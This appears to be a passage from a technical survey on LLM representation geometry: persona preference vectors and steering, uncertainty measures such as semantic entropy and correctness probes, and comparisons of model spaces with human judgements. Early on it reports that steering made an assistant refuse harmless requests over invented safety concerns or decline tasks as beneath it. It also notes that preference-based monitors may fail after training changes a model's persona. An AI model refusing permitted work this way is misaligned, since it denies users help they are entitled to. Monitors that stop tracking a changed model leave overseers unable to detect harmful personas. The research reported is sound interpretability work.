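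A correlation of 0.24 is low, so the personas share only part of what determines their preferences. The average cosine similarity between probes trained on different personas was only 0.09. This is only weak evidence that the personas use different features, because probes with very different weights can make similar predictions. Each probe's predictions also leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on, which limits how well it can measure another persona's preferences.

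Steering transferred much better than prediction. With the assistant's vector, the average probability that a persona chose the steered task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95.

Results were mixed for models whose persona came from further training instead of a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the standard model beat the baseline for all 11 characters tested. In Qwen, probes trained on either the default assistant or a sadistic version of the model could barely predict the other persona's preferences, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. A monitoring tool based on one persona's preferences could therefore fail after training changes the model's character.

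### Preference or compliance?

The preference vector might instead track how well a task fits the model's instructions. An evil prompt calls for harmful tasks, so a vector that tracked this fit would also score them higher. Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this explanation.

The researchers trained the probe without any persona prompt, and it also worked on the Llama characters, which had no persona prompt to comply with. Steering could make the evil persona choose a harmless task against its instructions. If the vector simply increased compliance, steering on either task's words should have pushed the evil persona towards the harmful task.

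Some prompts also gave the model conflicting preferences about a single task. For example, the model might be told that it loves mathematics and finds cheese tedious, then given a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't determine how to weigh the two, but the probe's scores still correlated with the model's choices (r = 0.88). In open-ended conversations, strong steering had effects that don't look like a simple change in obedience. Negative steering made the default assistant refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns, and positive steering made it turn down some tasks as beneath it.

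This evidence makes it unlikely that the vector represents compliance in general. But the vector might mark a particular task as the one the model is supposed to do, or make that task stand out. Either effect could make even the evil persona choose a harmless task. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation of this kind. A further test could ask the model which task it would rather avoid. Positive steering should make the model name the steered task less often if the vector represents how much the model favours it, but more often if the vector only makes it stand out.

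The vector also gave true statements higher scores than false ones in both models, and telling Gemma to lie reversed the difference. Lampinen and colleagues found similar reversals in probes for factual answers when a conversation changed the model's role. The vector may therefore track whether a text suits the current role, and preference between tasks may be one case of this. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes another evaluative direction, which represents whether a model is on the right track. Steering along it changed the model's stated confidence and how often it backtracked on mathematics problems.

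### What does it take to have a preference?

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. The researchers asked 20 models to choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. They were also more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. By this definition, the models have preferences regardless of what is in their activations. Gilg and colleagues have found part of the mechanism behind such preferences in Gemma.

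When a person prefers an outcome, we usually expect them to be willing to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this holds for seven models. They fitted utilities to the models' choices between outcomes, such as policies or saving lives in different countries, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

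Urging the models to make an effort improved their texts in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they could have done better. A consistent ranking can therefore predict a model's choices without making it work harder. Zhou and Ackerman didn't study activations, so we don't know whether steering along a preference vector would improve a model's work as well as change its choices.

The preference vector also doesn't show that a model enjoys or dislikes anything. Gilg and colleagues note that, on some theories of consciousness, evaluative representations are necessary but not sufficient for experiences that feel good or bad. Their experiments don't test for such experiences.

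A model might represent something as good without representing it as good for the model. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers steered models along a direction from bad to good while the text described a visit to one of several zones, and measured which zone the models chose. Steering during visits by a character called Maya changed the models' choices about as much as steering during their own visits. The ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. The models may have treated the zone as good, whoever was visiting it. Similarly, the preference vector might represent a task as good without representing it as something the model wants.

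## Does uncertainty in a model's outputs show in the geometry?

Suppose we ask a model five times for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital of Australia is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". We could measure its uncertainty by how evenly it spreads probability over the next token, by how much its answers differ in meaning, or by asking it how confident it is. These measures often give different results, and none establishes whether a particular answer is correct.

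### Entropy of tokens and of meanings

Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −sum of p log₂ p

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. It is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. In the earlier example, "river", "lake" and "piano" had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives 1.20 bits.

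Token entropy mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that always names Canberra may still be undecided about whether to start with "Canberra", "It's" or "The". Semantic entropy avoids this problem. We sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. The five answers above form groups of 3, 1 and 1, so the semantic entropy is

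−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits

Treating all five answers as different would give 2.32 bits. Researchers usually form the groups with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.

Some versions weight the answers by their probability instead of counting them. If the Canberra answers have 80% of the total probability, "Sydney" 15% and "Melbourne" 5%, the semantic entropy falls to 0.88 bits. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer tends to get less weight than a short one with the same meaning.

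### Asking the model how confident it is

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. On eight multiple-choice or classification tasks, they compared these ratings with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. Across the questions in a task, the average correlation between rating and probability was only 0.135.

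The correlation rose to 0.48 when they compared average ratings with average probabilities across tasks, models and prompts. Much of this came from instruction-tuned models having higher values of both than base models, which have only been pretrained. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was almost exactly zero. Averages also don't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer.

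A high correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probabilities it gives its answers wouldn't show that the two match, or that either is accurate. Suppose a model gives its answers to three groups of questions probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and rates its confidence at 8, 9 and 10 out of 10. The correlation is perfect, but each rating, divided by 10, is 0.3 higher than the probability. If 90% of the answers are correct, the ratings are about right on average and the probabilities are too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured correlation, closeness and calibration (agreement with the actual rate of correct answers) separately. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models.

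Many models gave nearly all their answers a high rating, which left little room to express differences between questions. Adding approval or criticism to the prompt could raise the ratings but didn't bring them closer to the internal probabilities.

### Measuring scatter instead of counting groups

Semantic entropy ignores how different the groups are. Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, drop the groups and measure how widely the answers scatter. They turn each sampled answer into a vector with a separate text encoder, scale the vectors to length 1, and calculate the length of their average:

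R = |z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N| / N

R is 1 if all the vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Suppose the three Canberra answers are all at (1, 0). If "Sydney" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "Melbourne" is at (0.6, 0.8), R is 0.92. If "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are instead at (0, 1) and (0, −1), R is 0.6. The semantic entropy is 1.37 bits in both cases.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues then fit a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve for directions, and use the inverse of its concentration as the uncertainty score. The concentration always increases with R, so this step doesn't change how questions rank by uncertainty. R² is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself, so the method has the same weaknesses as other uses of raw cosines.

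The table shows how well each method distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The figures are AUCs, averaged over the models tested.

| Questions | Models | Scatter | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 3 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| SQuAD (about a given passage) | 3 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 3 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| ScienceQA (with images) | 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

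Neither method is clearly better. The researchers used only 300 questions from each text dataset and 150 from ScienceQA, so many of the differences are within the margin of error. On ScienceQA, they used the same encoder to measure the scatter and to judge which answers were correct, which may have favoured the scatter method. Answers to the text questions needed only a small overlap in wording with the right answer to count as correct, so "the Battle of Waterloo" would pass if the right answer were "the Battle of Hastings".

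Other methods still group the answers but use embeddings to form the groups. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) embeds each answer together with its question and chooses the number of groups that makes them compact and well separated. This method had the best or joint-best AUC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But its margins over ordinary semantic entropy were often small (0.796 against 0.791 in one case), and the researchers used correctness labels to tune the grouping for each combination. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) lets an answer belong partly to several groups. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested models that handle several kinds of media and found that two measures of scatter performed considerably better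 than the researchers had expected.

### How should we compare two answers?

Whether we group answers or measure their scatter may matter less than how we compare each pair. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual comparisons on sets of 1,000 pairs. When they changed the key fact in a correct answer, a text encoder still gave the two versions an average cosine of 0.91. A language model's activations gave 0.87 for contradictory pairs with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". An entailment model made the opposite mistake, giving short and long versions of the same correct answer an average score of only 0.29.

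Either mistake could give the wrong entropy in the Australian example. If the entailment model fails to group the three Canberra answers together, we get five groups and 2.32 bits. If the encoder treats all five answers as nearly identical, we get one group and 0 bits.

A cosine of 0.91 between contradictory answers would be harmless if paraphrases always scored higher. A better test is whether a different comparison improves the uncertainty scores. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question along with the answer. Each training example had a correct answer a, another correct answer p and an incorrect answer n, and the loss was

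max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2)

If the two correct answers have a cosine of 0.9, and the incorrect answer has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct answer a, the loss is 0.1. The loss is zero when the gap between the two cosines is at least 0.2. All three answers are on the same topic, so the encoder has to distinguish correct from incorrect by the fact each one gives in answer to the question.

The new encoder improved existing methods in 120 of 126 comparisons. It raised the average AUC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726, and that of a scatter method based on cosines from 0.679 to 0.759. Five methods whose AUCs had differed by at most 0.07 all gained between 0.07 and 0.12, so how similarity was measured mattered at least as much as how the methods used it. Methods that used graded similarities still did slightly better than those that sorted answers into groups. The encoder was trained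 on correctness labels, but for different questions and a different language model.

### Uncertainty at the last step

All of these methods work from a model's outputs. We can also look for uncertainty in the activations that produce them.

Token entropy must show in the last activation, because the model calculates its next-token scores from that activation. Two tokens are equally likely when the activation has the same dot product with both unembedding vectors, and so lies on the boundary between their regions. Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, calls such activations blurred and measures part of the effect with 4p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. This is 1 if both are 50%, and 0.65 for "river" and "lake" in the earlier example. Modenbach's full measure also depends on the directions of the two tokens'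 vectors, so uncertainty has a direction as well as a size.

A choice between two tokens can have large effects later. Modenbach collected 4,000 points in models' answers to chess problems where swapping the two most likely tokens changed the move the model finally recommended. In one case, the tokens were "position" and "step" after the words "analyze the".

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A model may need to represent uncertainty about more than the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues started a line of research on this question by training small transformers on sequences from simple machines with hidden states (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

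One such machine endlessly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who sees only the digits doesn't know at first which step comes next. Write their belief as the probabilities that the next step is the 0, the 1 or the random digit, which start at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After each digit, the belief η changes to

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

For each state of the machine, the table T gives the probability that it produces the observed digit and moves to each other state. Suppose the first digit is 1. The 1 step always produces a 1, and the random step does so half the time, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/6. The random step follows the 1 step and the 0 step follows the random step, so the new belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next digit is also 1, only the random step could have produced it, so the belief becomes (1, 0, 0) and the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

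These beliefs are points in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and complete uncertainty at the centre. Different points can have the same token entropy. If the first two digits are 1 and 0, the belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two digits were also equally likely at the start, so the token entropy is 1 bit both times. But the third digit will reveal the machine's state, which the first digit could not do. A model that stored only its next-token probabilities could not tell these two beliefs apart and would predict worse later.

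For another machine with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional final activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The result was similar when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

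For a third machine, 36 beliefs were possible, and many gave the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented them well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the mapped activations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

This comparison is weaker evidence than the fractal, because the researchers fitted the map to the beliefs. If the activations have more dimensions than there are beliefs, a linear map can move 36 separate clusters to almost any positions. The fractal contains far more beliefs than the activations have dimensions, so a linear map could not reproduce it so easily. The comparison shows that the model keeps beliefs separate even when they predict the same next token, but not that it arranges them as the theory predicts.

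Shai and colleagues did not test whether the models use these positions to update their beliefs. They note that a realistic model of language would have more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model could store such beliefs only in compressed form.

### Beliefs about a bell curve

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for belief geometry in a model trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. The model's activations traced a smooth curve as the researchers varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700, and another curve, roughly at right angles to the first, as they varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200.

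In this case, the uncertainty in the model's outputs corresponds to a position in its space. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its standard deviation, and doubling the standard deviation adds one bit.

But this is uncertainty about the next number, which is different from uncertainty about the distribution. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, a good statistician would know the mean to within about 10, but the next number could easily be 100 away from it. We can't tell from the second curve alone whether it reflects uncertainty about the mean or a confident estimate that the numbers vary widely.

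The researchers also changed the distribution partway through a list. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 throughout. The model's predicted mean adapted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations also passed through states corresponding to a wider spread on their way from one distribution to the other.

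A mixture of the two distributions would behave like this. Suppose the model gives the new distribution a weight of 0.9 and the old one a weight of 0.1. The predicted mean is then 660, which is 90% of the way to the new value. But the standard deviation is

√(100² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 400²) ≈ 156

which is still more than half as large again as it should be. A small remaining doubt about which distribution applies can therefore affect the spread much more than the mean.

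Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model's prediction from 300 to 500 by steering its last-layer activations. Moving the activations in a straight line towards the centroid for 700 made the spread of the predictions much too large, while following a curve through the centroids for the means in between kept it close to 100. Steering along the direction of a linear probe also distorted the spread.

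Straight lines don't always have this effect. Apart from a rescaling, the model's last step is linear, so the midpoint of two activations gets the average of their scores. For two exact normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, that average is

−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / 4σ² = −(x − 500)² / 2σ² + constant

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same σ, so the widening must come from the rescaling or from differences between the model's predictions and exact normal distributions, perhaps for numbers far from the mean. The experiment shows that straight-line steering can change the spread by accident, but we can't assume it will do so wherever activations lie on a curve.

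### Undecided between two days

The weekday ring lets us test uncertainty about words. Positions between the days might represent indecision, although they don't seem to represent the time of day. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, for example, might mean "either Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by recording the activation at the final full stop of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The sentences ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other.

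As the split between the two days became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. They were 21–27% closer to the centre for an even split than when one day was certain. For pairs two days apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, but the activations stayed about as close to the nearest day's spoke. Once the other day of the pair became more likely, 76–95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke, and they moved outwards as that day became more likely still.

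Averaging all the activations for an even split would have hidden this. Some lie along one day's spoke and some along the other's, so their average falls between the two days, where there are few activations. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by analysing the two groups separately.

The result suggests that each day has its own direction, and that the distance along it reflects how strongly the sentence supports that day. It doesn't show where the model represents the less prominent day, which could be outside the plane of the ring or at an earlier token. Sentences that express uncertainty also don't necessarily make the model uncertain. "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" can describe a varied schedule that the speaker knows well. Some of the other prompts gave odds or percentages, which fit uncertainty about a single event better, but these don't measure the entropy of the model's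 own predictions.

### Two centroids for right and wrong

The correctness of an answer is separate from the model's certainty about it. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of correctness in the activations of 11 models. They mainly used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The models read each question followed by a supplied answer, either correct or incorrect, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token.

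The researchers then used the labels to find the directions most closely related to correctness. Probes worked best with only 2 to 8 of these directions, and adding more made them worse. In this small space, the researchers compared each activation x with the centroid for correct answers, μ_c, and the centroid for incorrect ones, μ_i:

confidence = e^(−|x − μ_c|) / (e^(−|x − μ_c|) + e^(−|x − μ_i|))

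An activation 1 unit from the correct centroid and 3 units from the incorrect one gets a confidence of 0.88. In nine models, this distance-based rule came within 0.02 AUC of a trained linear probe. It also needed few labels. In GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUC of 0.69, and 100 gave 0.76.

This result shows that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their average position. Allowing the two groups to have different shapes, or several centroids each, didn't help. The result doesn't show that the model stores correctness as two points, because two centroids give the same kind of flat boundary as a direction, as in the example about boats.

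P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, P(True) had AUCs of 0.44–0.64 in four models and semantic entropy had 0.55–0.60, while trained probes reached 0.80–0.94. But on three sets of standard questions, P(True) scored 0.93–0.95 in Qwen2-7B, about the same as the centroids (0.91–0.97). In these tests, the activations were therefore a better guide than the outputs only for the misconceptions.

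Comparing semantic entropy with a probe in this way is somewhat unfair. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a question vary, while a probe judges one particular answer. Semantic entropy can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect answer to the same question if both get the same entropy. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, which semantic entropy doesn't use.

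Steering with the probe's direction had a modest effect. Adding the direction to Qwen2-7B's activations lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Erasing the probe's direction left linear probes no better than chance, which shows that the erasure removed what the probes could detect, but not that the model needed the direction to answer questions.

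The probes transferred poorly when trained only on TruthfulQA. Their average AUCs were 0.39–0.66 on the three standard datasets. On HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers, they scored below chance, at 0.18–0.47. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the TruthfulQA one. So correctness was easy to read on each dataset, but along different directions. Training on several datasets raised the AUC on a dataset left out of training to 0.73–0.91 in five instruction-tuned models, but barely helped in the three GPT-2 models.

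This may be partly because a probe learns whatever separates the right answers from the wrong ones in its training data. On TruthfulQA, that could include whether an answer sounds like a popular myth. We also don't know how well these probes would detect errors in answers the models write themselves.

### Certain and wrong

Pretraining teaches a language model which continuations are likely, including mistakes that people often repeat. If a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Sydney" five times out of five, its semantic entropy is 0 bits and its answers have no scatter, but all five are wrong. More samples wouldn't reveal the error, because they only show what the model tends to write. Conversely, a model asked to name any Australian city might give five different correct answers, with a semantic entropy of 2.32 bits.

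Perfect calibration would not prevent confident errors either. If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 answers and perfectly calibrated, about five of them will be wrong. To detect those five, we need information that the confidence score doesn't contain. A correctness probe gets some of this information from people's labels, which is why it can reject a misconception that the model would repeat.

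No single distance in a model's space can measure all these kinds of uncertainty. Even for token entropy, the outputs don't determine which distance to use, because changing the coordinates can alter the distances without changing any token's probability.

The right reference point for measuring distance also depends on the question. In the triangle of beliefs, an activation farther from the centre indicates more certainty, whereas a wider spread of sampled answers' vectors around their average indicates less. The distance from the boundary between the two correctness centroids reflects how strongly the probe classifies an answer as correct or incorrect, and the probe can strongly classify an answer as incorrect even when the model assigns that answer nearly all the probability.

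## How closely do model spaces match human judgements and brain recordings?

To compare a model's space with a human one, researchers usually construct the human space from thousands of small choices people make, or else use recordings of brain activity, because they cannot read a concept's vector directly from a person's mind. They can build the model's space from its answers to the same questions or take it directly from its activations. Answers and activations can give quite different results for the same model.

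### Building a space from choices

In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one least like the others. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. The third object gives people something to compare each pair with, so they don't have to put a number on how similar a suit is to a car.

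A method called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), described in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), turns these choices into vectors. Each object gets a list of numbers, none of them negative, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) writes the probability that people leave out object k as

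P(k is the odd one out) = e^(x_i·x_j) / (e^(x_i·x_j) + e^(x_i·x_k) + e^(x_j·x_k))

Suppose the first number says how animal-like an object is and the second how artificial it is. If the suit is at (0, 1), the car at (0, 2) and the flamingo at (2, 0), the dot product is 2 for the suit and the car and 0 for the other two pairs. People should then pick the flamingo 79% of the time, and the suit and the car 11% each.

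The method adjusts the numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, without anyone deciding in advance what the numbers stand for. A penalty on their total size pushes most of them to zero. Rotating all the vectors together would leave every dot product unchanged, but it would usually create negative numbers or fewer zeros. The axes of this space therefore have a preferred orientation, unlike those of a residual stream, and researchers can often name them ("animal-related", for example).

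The largest dataset of this kind uses THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. In total, 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices, each among three objects, equal to about 0.44% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three. The space fitted to these choices has 66 dimensions.

People don't always agree on the odd one out, which limits how well any space can predict their choices. For the THINGS objects, this limit averages 67.2%. The 66 dimensions predict 64.1% of new choices, while random guessing would get 33.3%.

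In a variant of the task, the participant chooses which of two objects is more similar to a third. Researchers usually fit positions so that the chosen object is closer to the third in ordinary distance. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used this variant with 30 items and only three dimensions. The fitted space predicted 75% of new choices, the same as average agreement between people. This isn't directly comparable with 64.1%, because guessing between two options is right half the time.

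### Comparing two spaces

Suppose a human space puts the suit at (0, 0), the car at (3, 0) and the flamingo at (0, 4), while a model's space puts them at (10, 10), (10, 16) and (2, 10). The coordinates look unrelated, but the distances don't:

| Pair | Human space | Model's space |
|---|---|---|
| Suit and car | 3 | 6 |
| Suit and flamingo | 4 | 8 |
| Car and flamingo | 5 | 10 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two columns, and here the correlation is 1. RSA doesn't require matching the coordinates of one space to those of the other, so researchers can use it to compare very different systems. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study that compared magnetic recordings from human brains with the activity of single neurons in monkeys, using the same 92 pictures for both.

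Procrustes alignment instead tries to lay one space on top of the other. It may shift, rotate and rescale the space as a whole, but not stretch it in only one direction. In the example, we subtract (10, 10) from each of the model's points, halve the results and rotate them a quarter turn clockwise. The points then land exactly on the human ones. When the fit isn't perfect, researchers report

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances left over) / (sum of squared distances of the human points from their average)

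The two methods can disagree. If a second model's distances were 103, 104 and 105, their correlation with 3, 4 and 5 would still be 1, even though the three objects would be almost equally far apart. Procrustes alignment gives an R² of 0.92. (Three points are easy to align, so a score of 0.92 is worse than it sounds.)

Both methods also have the problem that a model's outputs don't determine the distances between its activations. Spaces built from a model's answers avoid this problem.

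### Answers and activations in the same model

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to two models. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures, as the human participants had, and ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects. Each made about 4.7 million choices, and the researchers fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices.

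| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own new choices predicted by the fitted space | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Ceiling for this prediction | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The first two rows show how well 66 numbers summarise each system's own choices, not how similar the systems are to each other. For the last row, the researchers assigned each of 1,112 objects to whichever of 18 categories, such as animals or vehicles, had the nearest centroid. All three spaces did better than guessing, which would get about 10% right, so they group objects into familiar categories.

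The three spaces also shared dimensions for animals, food and technology. Only the human space had dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and grids. This is unsurprising for ChatGPT, which was given descriptions that may not mention an object's colour. But Gemini was given the pictures, so its judgements seem to have relied less on these visual properties than people's did.

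None of these results use activations, which the developers of these two models don't release. Du and colleagues therefore also tested two open models on 48 objects. For each model, they made one table of similarities from its choices and another from the cosines between its internal vectors, then correlated each table with the one from people's choices.

| | Qwen2-VL 7B | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
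| Model's choices and people's choices | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Model's internal vectors and people's choices | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Model's internal vectors and its own choices | 0.38 | 0.55 |

In Qwen2-VL, the internal vectors matched people's choices slightly better than they matched the model's own choices. So a model's answers can be a poor guide to the distances between its internal vectors.

Qwen2-VL's activations could still contain the information people use, despite the lower figure. The model computes its choices from its activations, so whatever makes those choices resemble people's is available somewhere inside it. But cosine similarity also counts directions that are irrelevant to comparing objects. A fairer test of the activations would use some of the human choices to learn which directions to count, then check the result on objects it hadn't used.

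Researchers have also started to train models to match human judgements. Google DeepMind (2025) described how vision models organise objects differently from people, and found that reducing these differences made the models more robust and better at generalising. A model trained this way would match human judgements partly because researchers had fitted it to them, so its score would be weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a match.

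### The same test on 77 models

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 of the THINGS objects, including a lion, a banjo and a car. They then fitted a 30-dimensional space to each model's answers and compared it with the human space using Procrustes alignment.

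People picked the odd one out, while the models answered the variant with a named object, and the researchers used different methods to fit a space to each set of answers. To check whether this difference mattered, they applied both methods to the same human judgements of 77 concepts. The resulting spaces matched with an R² of 0.99.

The best model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reached an R² of 0.492, and the worst, GPT-J-6B, reached 0.025. The strongest predictor of a high score was instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. The table shows the scores of five models before and after instruction tuning.

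| Model | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |

The training didn't always help. For example, Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.175 to 0.103. But the overall result held when the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words.

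Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings models' representations closer to people's, but their data would fit equally well if tuning only made models better at following the prompt. A model that has only been pretrained may not answer the prompt as a question, or may tend to pick whichever option comes first. Its choices would then be noisy, and so would the space fitted to them, even if its activations represented lions and banjos just as people do. Models that scored higher on a standard test of instruction-following also tended to match people more closely (r = 0.68). To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare activations before and after instruction tuning.

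The researchers also compared the human space directly with fixed word vectors from fastText, a much simpler method that can't answer questions. The match was notably high for such a small system. Much of the human structure must therefore be easy to learn from text. GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored lower than some of the open models despite doing far better on other tests.

Studdiford and colleagues don't report how well one group of people would match another on this measure, so we can't tell how close 0.492 is to the best possible score.

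### Categories without typicality

The odd-one-out task mostly compares objects from different categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) also examined differences within categories, using models' vectors rather than their answers. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s in which people had rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories. A bandage, for example, is an atypical item of clothing.

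The researchers first sorted each model's vectors into clusters and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect match, more than 40 models averaged about 0.45 with their input embeddings and about 0.55 at their best layers. So the vectors reflect the human categories, but only partly.

The researchers then tested typicality. If a model's space works like a conceptual space with a prototype at the centre of each category, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. They calculated the cosine between each item and its category name, and compared the ranking of these cosines with the ranking of people's typicality ratings. For the input embeddings, the rank correlation was 0.38 in BERT, a model designed to encode text rather than generate it, and below 0.15 in most models that generate text. The correlations were generally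 even lower at the layers that best separated the categories.

This is evidence against a simple match between typicality and distance, but the test is limited because it uses the vector for the word "bird" as the centre of the category. That vector also has to represent how people use and spell the word, so the centroid of many bird names might be a better prototype. Typicality does seem to be recoverable from human similarity judgements, since the original SPoSE space could predict people's typicality ratings.

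Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories as

L = (bits needed to say which category an item is in) + β × (average squared distance of items from their category's centroid)

Lower scores are better. Dividing eight items into two groups of four takes 1 bit, while dividing them into eight groups of one takes 3 bits but reduces the distances to zero. With β set to 1, every model's clusters scored lower than the human categories. The researchers take this as a sign that people give up efficiency for richer, more flexible concepts.

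The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. K-means, the clustering method they used, picks groups to make the squared distances small. If we measure human categories by distances in a model's space, k-means clusters will nearly always score better, whatever people's concepts are for. The score also adds bits to squared distances, so the relative weight of the two depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every vector would quadruple the squared distances and leave the number of bits unchanged.

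### Similar ratings, different distances

A model's answers can match people's on one measure but not on another. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 211 students and several models to rate sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or concerning each was. The 240 sentences included idioms, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang ("This food is gas"), along with altered versions that lost the effect ("The gas is food").

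The researchers correlated the models' ratings directly with people's. They also treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector, calculated the distances between sentences, and used RSA to compare the models' distances with people's. The table gives the overall results for the second of two prompts.

| Model | Ratings | Distances between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
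| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
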